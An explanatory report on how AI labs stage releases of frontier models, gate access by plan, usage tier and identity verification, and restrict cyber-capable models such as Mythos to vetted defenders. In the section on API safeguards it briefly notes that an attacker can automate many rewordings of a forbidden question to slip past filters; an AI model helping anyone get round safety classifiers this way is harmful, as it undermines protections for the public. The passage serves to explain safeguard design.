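# Staged release of frontier AI models and identity checks for API users

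## What are the access tiers, and where did staged release come from?

Staged release is the practice of opening an AI model to successive groups of users instead of to everyone at once. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, use it for their frontier models, meaning their most capable models at the time. These labs have also begun asking some customers to prove who they are before using certain models or features. Both practices work because the model stays on servers that the lab or a cloud company runs, and users send it requests over the internet. Whoever runs the servers can decide who gets access and can change that decision later.

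### The routes to a model

The lab's customer is often somebody other than the person typing.

| Route | Who the customer is | Who the end user is |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer plan, free or paid | The person who signs up | The same person |
| Enterprise contract | A business | Its staff |
| The lab's own API | A developer or company | The developer, or whoever uses the developer's software |
| Cloud platform, such as Amazon Bedrock | A business with an account at the cloud provider | Its staff, or whoever uses its software |
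| Third-party product built on the API | The company that makes the product | The product's users, who need no account with the lab |

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the model it released in November 2026, covers most of these. It lists the Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise plans, but not the free plan. It also lists Anthropic's own developer platform, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry.

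An API, or application programming interface, lets a developer's software call the model directly, without a chat window. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) notes in a footnote that the "user" of its API may be the developer of an application or the person using that application, depending on context. Rate limits, which cap how much a customer can send in a given period, apply at the developer's level. In its 2026 documentation, OpenAI sets them for each organisation and each project, not for each user.

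Cloud access adds another company between the developer and the customer. In June, AWS (2026) offered Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 through two products, Amazon Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS, and told customers that Bedrock keeps their data within AWS. On Google Cloud, Anthropic distinguishes an "Anthropic managed" service from a "Google managed" one. So two businesses that both use Claude through the cloud may be dealing with different operators.

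### Terms

General availability means that any eligible customer can use a model without individual approval, but eligibility can carry significant conditions. When OpenAI announced *GPT-4 API general availability* in July 2023, existing developers with a history of successful payments got access that day, and OpenAI planned to admit new developers by the end of the month.

A limited preview is a release to a named or invited set of users, before general availability or in place of it. In June 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 only to a small group of customers who already had its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview. Access to the current version, Mythos 5.2, is similarly restricted. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to "all users".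 Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, writes "all eligible users", which fits the product page better. Organisations that want Mythos apply through one of two verification programmes, for life sciences or for cybersecurity.

Safeguard classifiers account for much of the difference between the two. Anthropic describes these as smaller, automated AI systems that detect things like a request for restricted biology work or a harmful answer. When a classifier is triggered, a less capable fallback model answers the request instead of Fable 5. The fallback was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch in June 2026, and Anthropic later changed it to Opus 5. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports Anthropic's figure that the safeguards activate in less than 5% of sessions. That is an average across all users, and a virologist or a security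 tester may well trigger them far more often. Anthropic told developers to plan for refusals, retries on another Claude model and new billing rules.

The hard cases for a classifier are dual-use requests, whose answers could help a defender or researcher as well as an attacker. For example, the owner of a piece of server software might ask for its exploitable flaw in order to fix it, and an intruder might use exactly the same words in order to break in. A filter based only on the text can't distinguish the two requests, so a lab that wants to help the owner has to learn something about the sender.

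Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. It is an ordinary engineering technique. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), for example, mentions distilled versions of a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that run on a single graphics processor. Labs object when a customer distills their models without permission, and Fable 5 launched with classifiers for that as well.

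Zero data retention (ZDR) is a contract term under which the lab does not store a customer's prompts and answers after processing them. A law firm might insist on it for client files. However, WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5 as a Mythos Class AI Model* (2026) reported that Anthropic retains data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days even when the customer has a zero-retention agreement. By September Anthropic was calling models under such rules "Covered Models". AWS (2026) said the extra retention, safety-review and access policies apply wherever those models are available, and promised a system that would let eligible customers keep the data in a cloud environment they control.

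### Staging, tiers and identity checks

A customer who cannot use a model may be up against any of three arrangements, and from the outside they look alike.

Staged release gives some customers access to a model before others. ChatGPT subscribers got GPT-4 in March 2023, and most developers got it in July, which ended the staging. Differences between tiers are terms of sale and continue after launch. They do not always favour customers who pay more. After GPT-5 came out, VentureBeat relayed one app maker's report that the $30 Team plan allowed only 200 manually selected "Thinking" messages a week, far fewer than the $20 Plus plan. Identity checks, such as OpenAI's organisation verification, depend on what customers can prove, and customers cannot bypass them by waiting or paying more.

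Mythos is the case most likely to confuse readers, because limiting it to vetted partners looks like the first stage of a public release, yet the limit has stayed in place so far. Anthropic has released Mythos and Fable together three times, in June, on 1 September and on 9 November 2026, and has kept the division between them each time. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described the September Mythos as still limited to vetted partners, while announcing that the new Fable was generally available. Nobody has yet gained access to Mythos by waiting for a public release, though applying might work.

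### GPT-2 in four steps

Later writers often return to the case of GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI had trained it in four sizes but at first published only the smallest, because it feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the release schedule: 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI made each version available to everyone and staged the release by capability, using size as a rough measure of it.

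In the meantime, four research institutions studied the model under a non-commercial agreement, through a secure interface for sampling its text, or both. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The medium model scored 6.07, the next size up 6.72 and the largest 6.91. Because the last increase was so small, OpenAI became more inclined to release the largest model. Staged release was meant to work this way, with measurements at one size informing the decision about the next. Other results were less reassuring. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist material and used it to generate synthetic propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, but the company had said in August that a working system would probably need 99.9% or better.

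OpenAI released the full model all the same, partly because it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. I

t had looked mainly at public forums, though, and Solaiman and colleagues concede that states and sophisticated criminals are harder to observe. They expected staging to affect mostly attackers of low and middling skill. The delay was never entirely OpenAI's to control, either: by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Without a comparison case, nobody can say whether the nine months prevented any harm.

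The stages did provide extra time, which *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes using to test for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society adapt. It also proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing theirs after an unflattering finding. Solaiman and colleagues had found that every partnership needed its own negotiated contract. They suggested vetting participants once and then giving them several models on the same terms. Seven years later, Anthropic took much the same approach when it decided to give Mythos 5 to customers who already had Mythos Preview.

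### The waitlists for GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI stopped releasing the model itself with GPT-3 in June 2020. Developers could instead request access to an API, which OpenAI (2020) launched in private beta "rather than general availability". The company gave three reasons: revenue would pay for its research, most organisations could not afford to run such a large model, and OpenAI could adjust access if harmful uses emerged. OpenAI reviewed each application before it could go live, asking how open-ended it was, how the developer would deal with misuse, and who the end users were.

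OpenAI dropped the waitlist on 18 November 2021, crediting progress with safeguards, including a free content filter and models that followed instructions better (OpenAI, 2021). *Lessons learned*, which it posted the following March, gives the best argument for having started small. OpenAI had worried most about disinformation and had capped the length of generated text to hinder it. It then caught hundreds of actors misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies, and a pilot study found that the length caps had little effect on violations. OpenAI was reporting on itself and published no breakdown of cases, but its account is easier to believe because the company was admitting that its forecasts had been off.

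OpenAI used a waitlist for text access to GPT-4 in March 2023 mostly because it was short of computing power, rather than as a safety measure. More than 50 outside experts had tested the model for risks before the launch. ChatGPT Plus subscribers got it immediately, with a usage cap, while developers joined a list that OpenAI would work through gradually "to balance capacity with demand". Developers could move up the list by contributing tests of the model's performance, according to *GPT-4 is here! OpenAI's newest language model*, a post on the company's forum. Image input went to a single partner first.

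### Structured access and the gradient of release

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) supplied a theory for what OpenAI had started doing with GPT-3. A model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A developer cannot take the file back after publishing it, and publishing only part of it works badly. For example, Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online could use the full chatbot, while the rest could not use it at all.

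Shevlane's alternative is for the developer to keep the model file and let others use the model under two sets of controls. The first governs who may use the model, for what, and how often. The second stops users from modifying or copying the model to get around the first, for instance by capping queries to make distillation harder. GPT-2's release does not qualify, because OpenAI had no control over a version once it was released, and Shevlane classes it as "selective disclosure". The chapter also raises the possibility of tiered access for different types of actor, an approach the labs have since taken.

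One worry is that companies with a commercial interest end up deciding who may use what. Shevlane replies that open publication lets each person use the technology but gives them no say over how others use it. That say would have to come from regulation or an independent body. This seems right, but it depends on institutions that mostly didn't exist. A year later, Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, still found no standards body for release decisions.

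Solaiman's paper arranges the options in six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted (a simple interface on the developer's servers), API or cloud, downloadable, and fully open. Staged release doesn't fit neatly into this order because a schedule can end at another level, like GPT-2's, which ended with the model available to download. Solaiman treats gating, or selecting who gets access, as a further choice that developers can combine with hosted, API or downloadable access. Approved users can still let others in by sharing a screen or a password, or by passing on the model's weights (the file of learned parameters) if they have them. When Stability AI tried a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened.

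*Beyond Release*, the 2025 sequel, distinguishes availability from access. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, so the model is available, but running it takes at least eight high-end Nvidia processors, which cost $200,000 or more upfront. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights private and paid for hosting, so customers didn't need that hardware. Solaiman and colleagues sort the barriers to access into resourcing, technical usability and utility, and point out that an easy interface helps everyone, including malicious people with few technical skills. By that reasoning, moving a model from the API into a consumer app changes who can misuse it, even if developers have had it for months.

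OpenAI studied GPT-2 during its nine-month staged release, after which everyone could download the same model. Labs in 2026 still stage releases to gain time and ration computing power, but they also base access on who the user is. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on the same day from the same underlying model, and which one a security company can use depends on what it can show Anthropic about itself.

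## In what order do subscribers, businesses and developers get a new model?

In 2026, paying subscribers usually got a new general-purpose model before developers and businesses, or on the same day. OpenAI has repeatedly released models in its own apps before its API, while Anthropic and Google have mostly released them in both at once. The main exceptions are OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, two models with unusually strong hacking abilities, which went to selected organisations before ordinary customers. Most of these launches left out free users.

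The known gaps are short, from one day to about two weeks. (Codex, which appears in several rows, is OpenAI's coding agent. Some of the models built for it share its name.)

| Model | First group | Later groups | Days between | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | Codex users with a ChatGPT subscription, 15 Sept 2025 | Codex users with an API key, 23 Sept | 8 | None in the update notice |
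| Gemini 3 Pro | Google's app, Search and developers, 18 Nov 2025 | – | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Paid ChatGPT plans, 5 Feb 2026 | GitHub Copilot, 9 Feb; API "soon" | 4 to Copilot | API access had to be safe to enable |
| GPT-5.5 | Paid ChatGPT and Codex plans, 23 April 2026 | API, 24 April | 1 | API needs "different safeguards" |
| Claude Fable 5 | Paid plans, API and cloud, June 2026 | Subscribers to need usage credits after 22 June, later postponed | 0 | Computing capacity, for the credits |
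| Claude Fable 5.1 | General availability, 1 Sept 2026 | – | 0 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Organisations in Daybreak Access, 3 Sept 2026 | Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise, API and cloud "in the coming days" | About a week at most | None with the schedule |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Selected cyber defenders, 28 Oct 2026 | AI Ultra subscribers, paying developers and businesses, 10 Nov; no date for cheaper plans | 13 | US government testing; tuning of safeguards |
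| Claude Fable 5.2 | Paid plans, API and cloud, 9 Nov 2026 | – | 0 | – |
| Gemini 4 Neon | AI Pro and Ultra subscribers, paying developers, 18 Nov 2026 | – | No gap reported | – |

These are public dates, and other people had usually been using the model for some time by then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) mentions nearly 200 "trusted early-access partners" who gave feedback before the launch. OpenAI's own staff had Astra for weeks before its release. Cornelißen's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) reports that Wiz, Google's cloud security business, used Gemini 4 Argon to find serious flaws in the programming language PHP on 19 August 2026. That was 55 days before Google opened Argon to customers.

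### Computing capacity

Every answer takes up processor time, and a lab can't add processors overnight. Customers also compete with the lab's own research for them. Asked in July 2026 how Google divides its TPUs, the AI chips it designs itself, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that the first priority was what Google needed "to compete at the frontier in terms of AGI development", as 9to5Google (2026) reported. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches people at most kinds of work.)

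Subscriptions make scarce capacity hard to ration because a subscriber pays the same each month whether they ask the model ten questions or have it work for two days. An API customer pays for every token (a fragment of text), and so has a reason to use less.

Anthropic included Claude Fable 5 in paid plans at launch in June 2026, but only until 22 June. After that, subscribers were to buy usage credits to keep using it. This reversed the order of a staged release, since subscribers' access was to narrow after launch rather than widen. Safety doesn't explain the rule, because a subscriber who bought credits could have kept using the model with the same filters.

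Anthropic then extended the deadline, though an outsider can't easily tell why. It may have found more computing power or worried about subscribers leaving. Some of the extra time may also have made up for days that customers lost when access to Fable 5 was disrupted after launch. The pressure seems to have eased by November. Anthropic sold Fable 5.2 on its paid plans and cut the API price from $10 to $8 per million input tokens and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens.

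### Price and plan level

Some features start on the most expensive subscription and stay there. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Plus subscribers got the standard model, but only Pro, Business and Enterprise users got GPT-5.5 Pro, a variant for harder questions. The API prices suggest that cost is the reason. OpenAI listed GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, and GPT-5.5 Pro at $30 and $180, six times as much. If running costs differ by a similar ratio, a cheap flat-rate plan that included GPT-5.5 Pro would lose money on heavy users.

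Google has done the same with Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini models spend longer on a problem. In 2025 it opened the Gemini 2.5 version to subscribers of AI Ultra, its top plan. Briefly's *Google releases Gemini 2.5 Deep Think for AI Ultra subscribers* quotes the explanation that the mode "uses more compute resources than other models" and takes several minutes to answer. Particle.news' *Google Rolls Out Major Upgrade to Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports that Ultra subscribers got a later upgrade straight away, while researchers and enterprises had to request early API access.

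A high price covers the computing cost of each user and also limits the number of users, so price and capacity are hard to separate. Gemini 4 Carbon followed this pattern when it left its restricted phase in November 2026 and became available to AI Ultra subscribers. The cheapest Ultra plan costs about $100 a month in the US, and Google gave no timeline for bringing Carbon to cheaper plans (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). Even Ultra subscribers had daily limits when they used Carbon in Search.

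Gemini 4 Neon came out eight days later, on 18 November, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it just below the leading models (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* lists Neon for both Ultra and the cheaper AI Pro plan, so AI Pro subscribers who had been waiting for Carbon got Neon instead.

Labs also use plan rules to promote particular products. In ChatGPT, GPT-5.5 was available from the Plus plan upwards, but subscribers on Go, a cheaper plan, could use it in Codex. OpenAI seems to have done this to get people to try Codex. Risk and computing cost explain it less well, since coding agents tend to use more tokens than chat does.

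### OpenAI's gap between its apps and its API

OpenAI held back API access to both GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5, citing safety both times. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) announced the model for paid ChatGPT plans on 5 February and said the company was "working to safely enable API access soon". It was the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's scale for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could automate a cyberattack from start to finish and described its safeguards as precautionary.

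OpenAI was more explicit with GPT-5.5, saying that "API deployments require different safeguards" and that it was working these out with partners and customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* called the wait for API access a meaningful delay for enterprises that build on the API. The delay lasted one day. On 24 April, OpenAI opened the API and updated the model's system card, its published safety documentation, to describe the additional safeguards.

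The technical argument for treating the two routes differently is sound. In Codex, OpenAI controls the software around the model. It knows which account sent a request and the earlier steps of the task, and it can hand a suspicious request to a weaker model without breaking anything. It did this with GPT-5.3-Codex, using GPT-5.2 to answer some requests that its systems flagged as risky.

When a company uses the API, its developers write the software that sends requests to the model. They choose the instructions, and they may be passing on requests from thousands of people with whom the lab has no relationship. They can also automate requests, so an attacker can try a thousand wordings of a forbidden question to find one that gets through. A safeguard that goes unnoticed in an app can also break a customer's product. For example, if the lab switches to another model halfway through a job,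 the product may no longer behave as it did in testing.

In Fable 5.2, the fallback works automatically in most Claude apps, but API customers have to configure it themselves. Anthropic still released the model in the apps and the API at the same time. So an API may need different protections without needing a later release date, provided that the lab has those protections ready at launch.

Safety may not be the only reason for OpenAI's delay. OpenAI's *Codex 升級全新登場* (2025), the Chinese version of its announcement of GPT-5-Codex, dates the launch to 15 September 2025 and the opening to developers with an API key to 23 September, eight days later. The launch came almost five months before OpenAI first rated a model High for cybersecurity, so the practice of launching in Codex first predates the safety reason OpenAI later gave for it.

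OpenAI does not seem to have kept new models from companies that compete with Codex. GitHub began offering GPT-5.3-Codex in Copilot, a rival coding assistant, four days after the launch (GitHub, 2026). The chief executive of Cursor, another rival, praised GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's launch post, so Cursor presumably had early access. The delays mainly affected developers whom OpenAI had not invited. This fits the safety explanation fairly well, because OpenAI could discuss controls directly with GitHub or Cursor but can't do so with every holder of an API key.

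### Businesses come both first and last

Businesses that a lab picks as partners may use a new model weeks before the public does, but employees of ordinary business customers may have to wait for an administrator to turn it on.

OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations through a programme called Daybreak Access, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, quotes OpenAI's promise that "all ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business, and Enterprise users" would follow over the coming days. The model was out a week later, but enterprise access was "off by default at launch", according to OpenAI's post for business customers, *GPT‑6 Astra*. A student on the Plus plan could therefore be using Astra while a bank analyst, whose employer paid far more in total, was still waiting for the IT department to turn it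 on.

The caution is understandable, because Astra can operate the applications on a person's computer. OpenAI tested it in business scenarios where it might expose confidential information, share a dashboard too widely or delete data. Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still produced some. New controls let administrators restrict Astra to approved websites and desktop applications and manage uploads and downloads. Companies have to choose these settings and accept the charges, since administrators enable the model under their company's own price list and contract.

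Data terms can also delay a company's use of a new model. In November 2026, Anthropic's 30-day retention rule still applied to Fable 5.2 by default, with a temporary exception for eligible customers who have zero data retention. A company would want to know whether the exception covered it before letting staff use the model.

GitHub had a similar arrangement for GPT-5.3-Codex. Copilot offered the model on both individual and business plans, but administrators of the Business and Enterprise plans had to enable it before their developers could choose it. In both cases, the lab or platform had made the model available to the company, and the company decided when its staff could use it.

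Early access benefits both the lab and the businesses that receive it. Early partners find faults, help tune the safeguards and provide advertising. The launch post for GPT-5.5 quotes an NVIDIA engineer as saying that losing access felt like an amputation. Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, said it was integrating Astra on launch day. A software company that can announce support that early has an advantage over competitors still waiting for access.

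### API usage tiers

A developer who gets API access on launch day may be able to make only limited use of it. Labs place API accounts on usage tiers, which limit how many requests and tokens an account may send per minute and how much it may spend in a month. A new account starts on a low tier and moves up automatically as its owner spends more and, at some labs, as time passes.

In 2025, an OpenAI account entered Tier 1 after paying $5. It reached Tier 5, the top tier, after paying $1,000 in total, provided at least 30 days had passed since its first successful payment. The waiting period matters because someone with a stolen card can spend $1,000 in an afternoon, but the cardholder will often notice within a month. The limits also protect capacity, since a new customer can't suddenly take up a large share of the servers.

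API providers can also use tiers to decide who gets a new model first. In September 2024 OpenAI limited API access to o1-preview, its first "reasoning" model, to developers on Tier 5, who could send 20 requests a minute. A year earlier, it had given GPT-4 first to developers with a history of successful payments. Google used a simpler rule in November 2026, making Carbon and Neon available on the paid tier of the Gemini API.

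Usage tiers and identity verification are separate requirements, though either can keep a developer from using a model. A tier depends on an account's payment history and age, not on who uses it. A criminal with working payment cards can reach the top tier over time, while a hospital's security team with a new account starts at the bottom, whatever its reasons for wanting access. Passing an identity check does not by itself raise a rate limit.

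Tiers limit misuse mainly by limiting volume. This helps against spam or copying a model through millions of queries, but much less when one good answer is enough, such as an explanation of how to exploit a particular flaw.

### Safety or sales?

OpenAI's more dangerous models have not taken longer to reach the API, which suggests that safety does not mainly determine the release order. GPT-5-Codex, released before OpenAI first rated a model High in cybersecurity, took eight days to reach the API. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI rated High in both cybersecurity and biology, took one day. Astra, the first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, the level above High, was on the API by the following week.

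A defender of the safety explanation could argue that a lab does most of its safety work before launch and needs the gap only to finish the API version, so the length of the wait is the wrong thing to measure. OpenAI tightened its filters as its models improved, and warned GPT-5.5 users that they might find the new filters "annoying initially". This argument seems plausible to a degree, but it implies that the order in which ordinary customers get a model contributes little to safety.

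The differences between subscriptions seem almost entirely commercial. Customers must pay more to move from Plus to Pro, or from AI Pro to AI Ultra, but they don't have to prove anything about themselves or their intentions. A higher price may deter some casual troublemakers, but it would deter few people who expect to make money from an attack.

The commercial explanation does not fit the API delays well, however. A lab earns money from every token that developers buy, and a delay gives developers a reason to try a competitor's model. OpenAI may want to steer people towards Codex, but it gave early access to companies that compete with Codex, and the GPT-5.5 delay was too short to win many customers. The safety reason is probably genuine for the two 2026 models, though it explains a delay of only days.

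The two motives are easier to tell apart in Anthropic's three Fable releases. Anthropic opened each one to paying customers and developers at the same time, and addressed the danger by using filters and restricting Mythos to vetted organisations. Only the requirement for usage credits treated some ordinary customers differently from others, and the reasons for it were capacity and money.

### Gemini 4 Carbon's thirteen days

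Carbon is the hardest case to classify. Google announced it on 28 October 2026, two weeks after Argon had reached paying users, and released it only to "a subset of cyber defenders". More partners were to follow through Fairwind, a Google programme for organisations such as governments, telecoms companies and healthcare providers. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* that Google planned to collect feedback and refine the safeguards before admitting developers, businesses and consumers. Google also cited its participation in voluntary US government testing, as Cornelißen notes. It promised wider access "as soon as possible" but gave no date.

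Google was less careful a year earlier. It released Gemini 3 Pro "across a suite of Google products" on a single day, 18 November 2025, according to its announcement, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*. It held back only the Deep Think mode, for safety testers. By October 2026, among other changes, the models had become better at hacking. Carbon scored 88.2% on a test of finding vulnerabilities in real software, and 54.8% on a test of whether flaws can be exploited. Google ran these tests without guardrails, so they measure what the model could do for someone who got past the filters.

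The restriction also had a commercial advantage. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Carbon entered the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in first place, with 59 points to 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6 Astra. Google could advertise the top score before it had to serve the model to the public. In the meantime, ordinary developers could not check Google's figures on the model's behaviour. Cornelißen complains that nobody outside the programme could, which is a slight overstatement. Artificial Analysis had tested the model, and a video reviewer who works with VentureBeat also had early access, according to *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026).

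*Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced on 10 November that the model was open to "developers, enterprises, scientists, and consumers". Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 the day before and taken first place on the index. The timing isn't strong evidence that Google hurried, because Google had been preparing a wider release for two weeks, and a launch across Search, the Gemini app and the API is difficult to arrange overnight.

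The low API price is evidence against capacity as the main reason for the delay. Until the end of November, Google charged API customers $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the standard rate and a quarter of what Anthropic charged for Fable 5.2. A company that was very short of chips would not normally discount its most demanding model. The discount looks more like an attempt to win developers over. The expensive plan and the daily limits applied to consumers, who pay a flat fee.

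Most likely, safety testing and work on the safeguards caused the initial restriction, and commercial considerations shaped who got Carbon afterwards and at what price. When Google opened Carbon to paying customers, it kept a specialised cybersecurity version with fewer guardrails inside Fairwind and left it out of the Ultra subscription, which also supports the safety explanation.

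## Why are some models given first to selected organisations?

Labs give some models to selected organisations first so that those organisations can fix their software before attackers get comparable tools. Google did this for thirteen days with Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic had done it on a larger scale six months earlier with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding ways to break into software.

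### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The public first heard of Mythos about two weeks before the launch, when Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft blog post through a badly configured website. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that the draft predicted a wave of models that could exploit vulnerabilities "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders". A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a working attack that uses it.

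Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026) on 7 April 2026, together with a programme for using the model defensively. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available.

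Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners. They were seven large technology companies (Microsoft, Google, AWS, Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom), two security firms (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Most organisations needed an invitation. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) describes an allow-list for Amazon Bedrock and says that AWS staff would contact the organisations on it. Maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, could apply through a separate programme.

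Anthropic set the price at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, about four to five times what OpenAI charged for GPT-5.5 later that month. Few participants would have paid this at first, because Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. It also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

In an update on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Outsiders could not check most of these results because Anthropic withheld the details until patches were widely used.

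On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. They included suppliers of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, few of which had been in the original group. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In October Anthropic announced that it would move Glasswing's members into the top level of a verification programme to which security teams could apply without waiting for an invitation.

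### The head-start argument

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes the purpose as giving defenders "a head start". For that to justify withholding a model from everyone else, four things need to be true:

1. The model finds flaws faster than people fix them.
2. Comparable models will soon be widespread, whatever one lab does.
3. Defenders can patch the important flaws in the meantime.
4. Choosing who gets access keeps attackers out during that time.

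Anthropic's scan of open-source software strongly supports the claim that vulnerabilities are found faster than they are fixed. Mythos Preview scanned more than 1,000 projects and flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, rating 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, checked 1,752 of those. They judged 90.6% to be real, but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. People take much longer to check the reports than the model takes to produce them, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

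Security writer Bruce Schneier and David Lie had complained in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) that nobody outside Anthropic knew how often the model raised false alarms. The May figures partly address this complaint, but they cover reports that experts had time to check. Results look worse when maintainers have to do the checking. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

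Schneier and Lie also pointed out that a security company, Aisle, had replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, public models. Withholding Mythos achieves little if ordinary models can do the same work, but a flaw is easier to find after somebody has announced it. The difference between models also seems larger for exploits than for discovery. Mythos turned Firefox vulnerabilities into 181 usable attacks, while Anthropic's previous best model produced two.

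Anthropic predicted in June that "many other AI companies" would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI released Astra in September and Google released Carbon in October, both to selected organisations first because of the models' hacking abilities. The forecast was about right on speed, although two companies aren't "many". Anthropic also warned that somebody might release such a model without safeguards. Astra and Carbon both came with safeguards, so they provide little evidence about that danger.

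Anthropic shortened the head start by releasing Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Glasswing. Fable's filters blocked hacking requests, but an attacker who bypassed them would have had much the same tool as Glasswing's partners.

### Can defenders patch in time?

Patching is the weakest part of the argument. By 22 May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. That was early, since the software industry normally allows 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But in November, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings reported by Anthropic, with only 217 marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 of those findings and 15 of the fixes since September.

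*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) treats the 217 as the total for the whole project, which can't be right because Mozilla alone had fixed 271 vulnerabilities by May. In October, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws, more than three times the number VulnCheck examined. So VulnCheck's count probably leaves out most of the partners' work on their own products. Anthropic had also said in May that it was likely to miss fixes that maintainers made without a public notice.

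It seems most likely that companies with paid engineers can patch their own code quickly, while volunteers who maintain open-source projects can't keep up. Business customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks using a weaker, public model. But big companies' products also depend on open-source code. Anthropic responded in August with $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers. The credits should pay for a lot of scanning and patch-writing, but they may not give volunteers more time to review the results.

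A patch protects users only once they install it, and publishing it shows attackers where to look. In Anthropic's testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Once attackers have a model like that, a hospital that takes a month to install updates benefits little from defenders' early access.

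VulnCheck found real attacks on only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities it attributed to Anthropic. This may mean that the flaws weren't very important, as VulnCheck's headline suggests. The number could also be low because defenders fixed the dangerous ones in time, so it is weak evidence either way.

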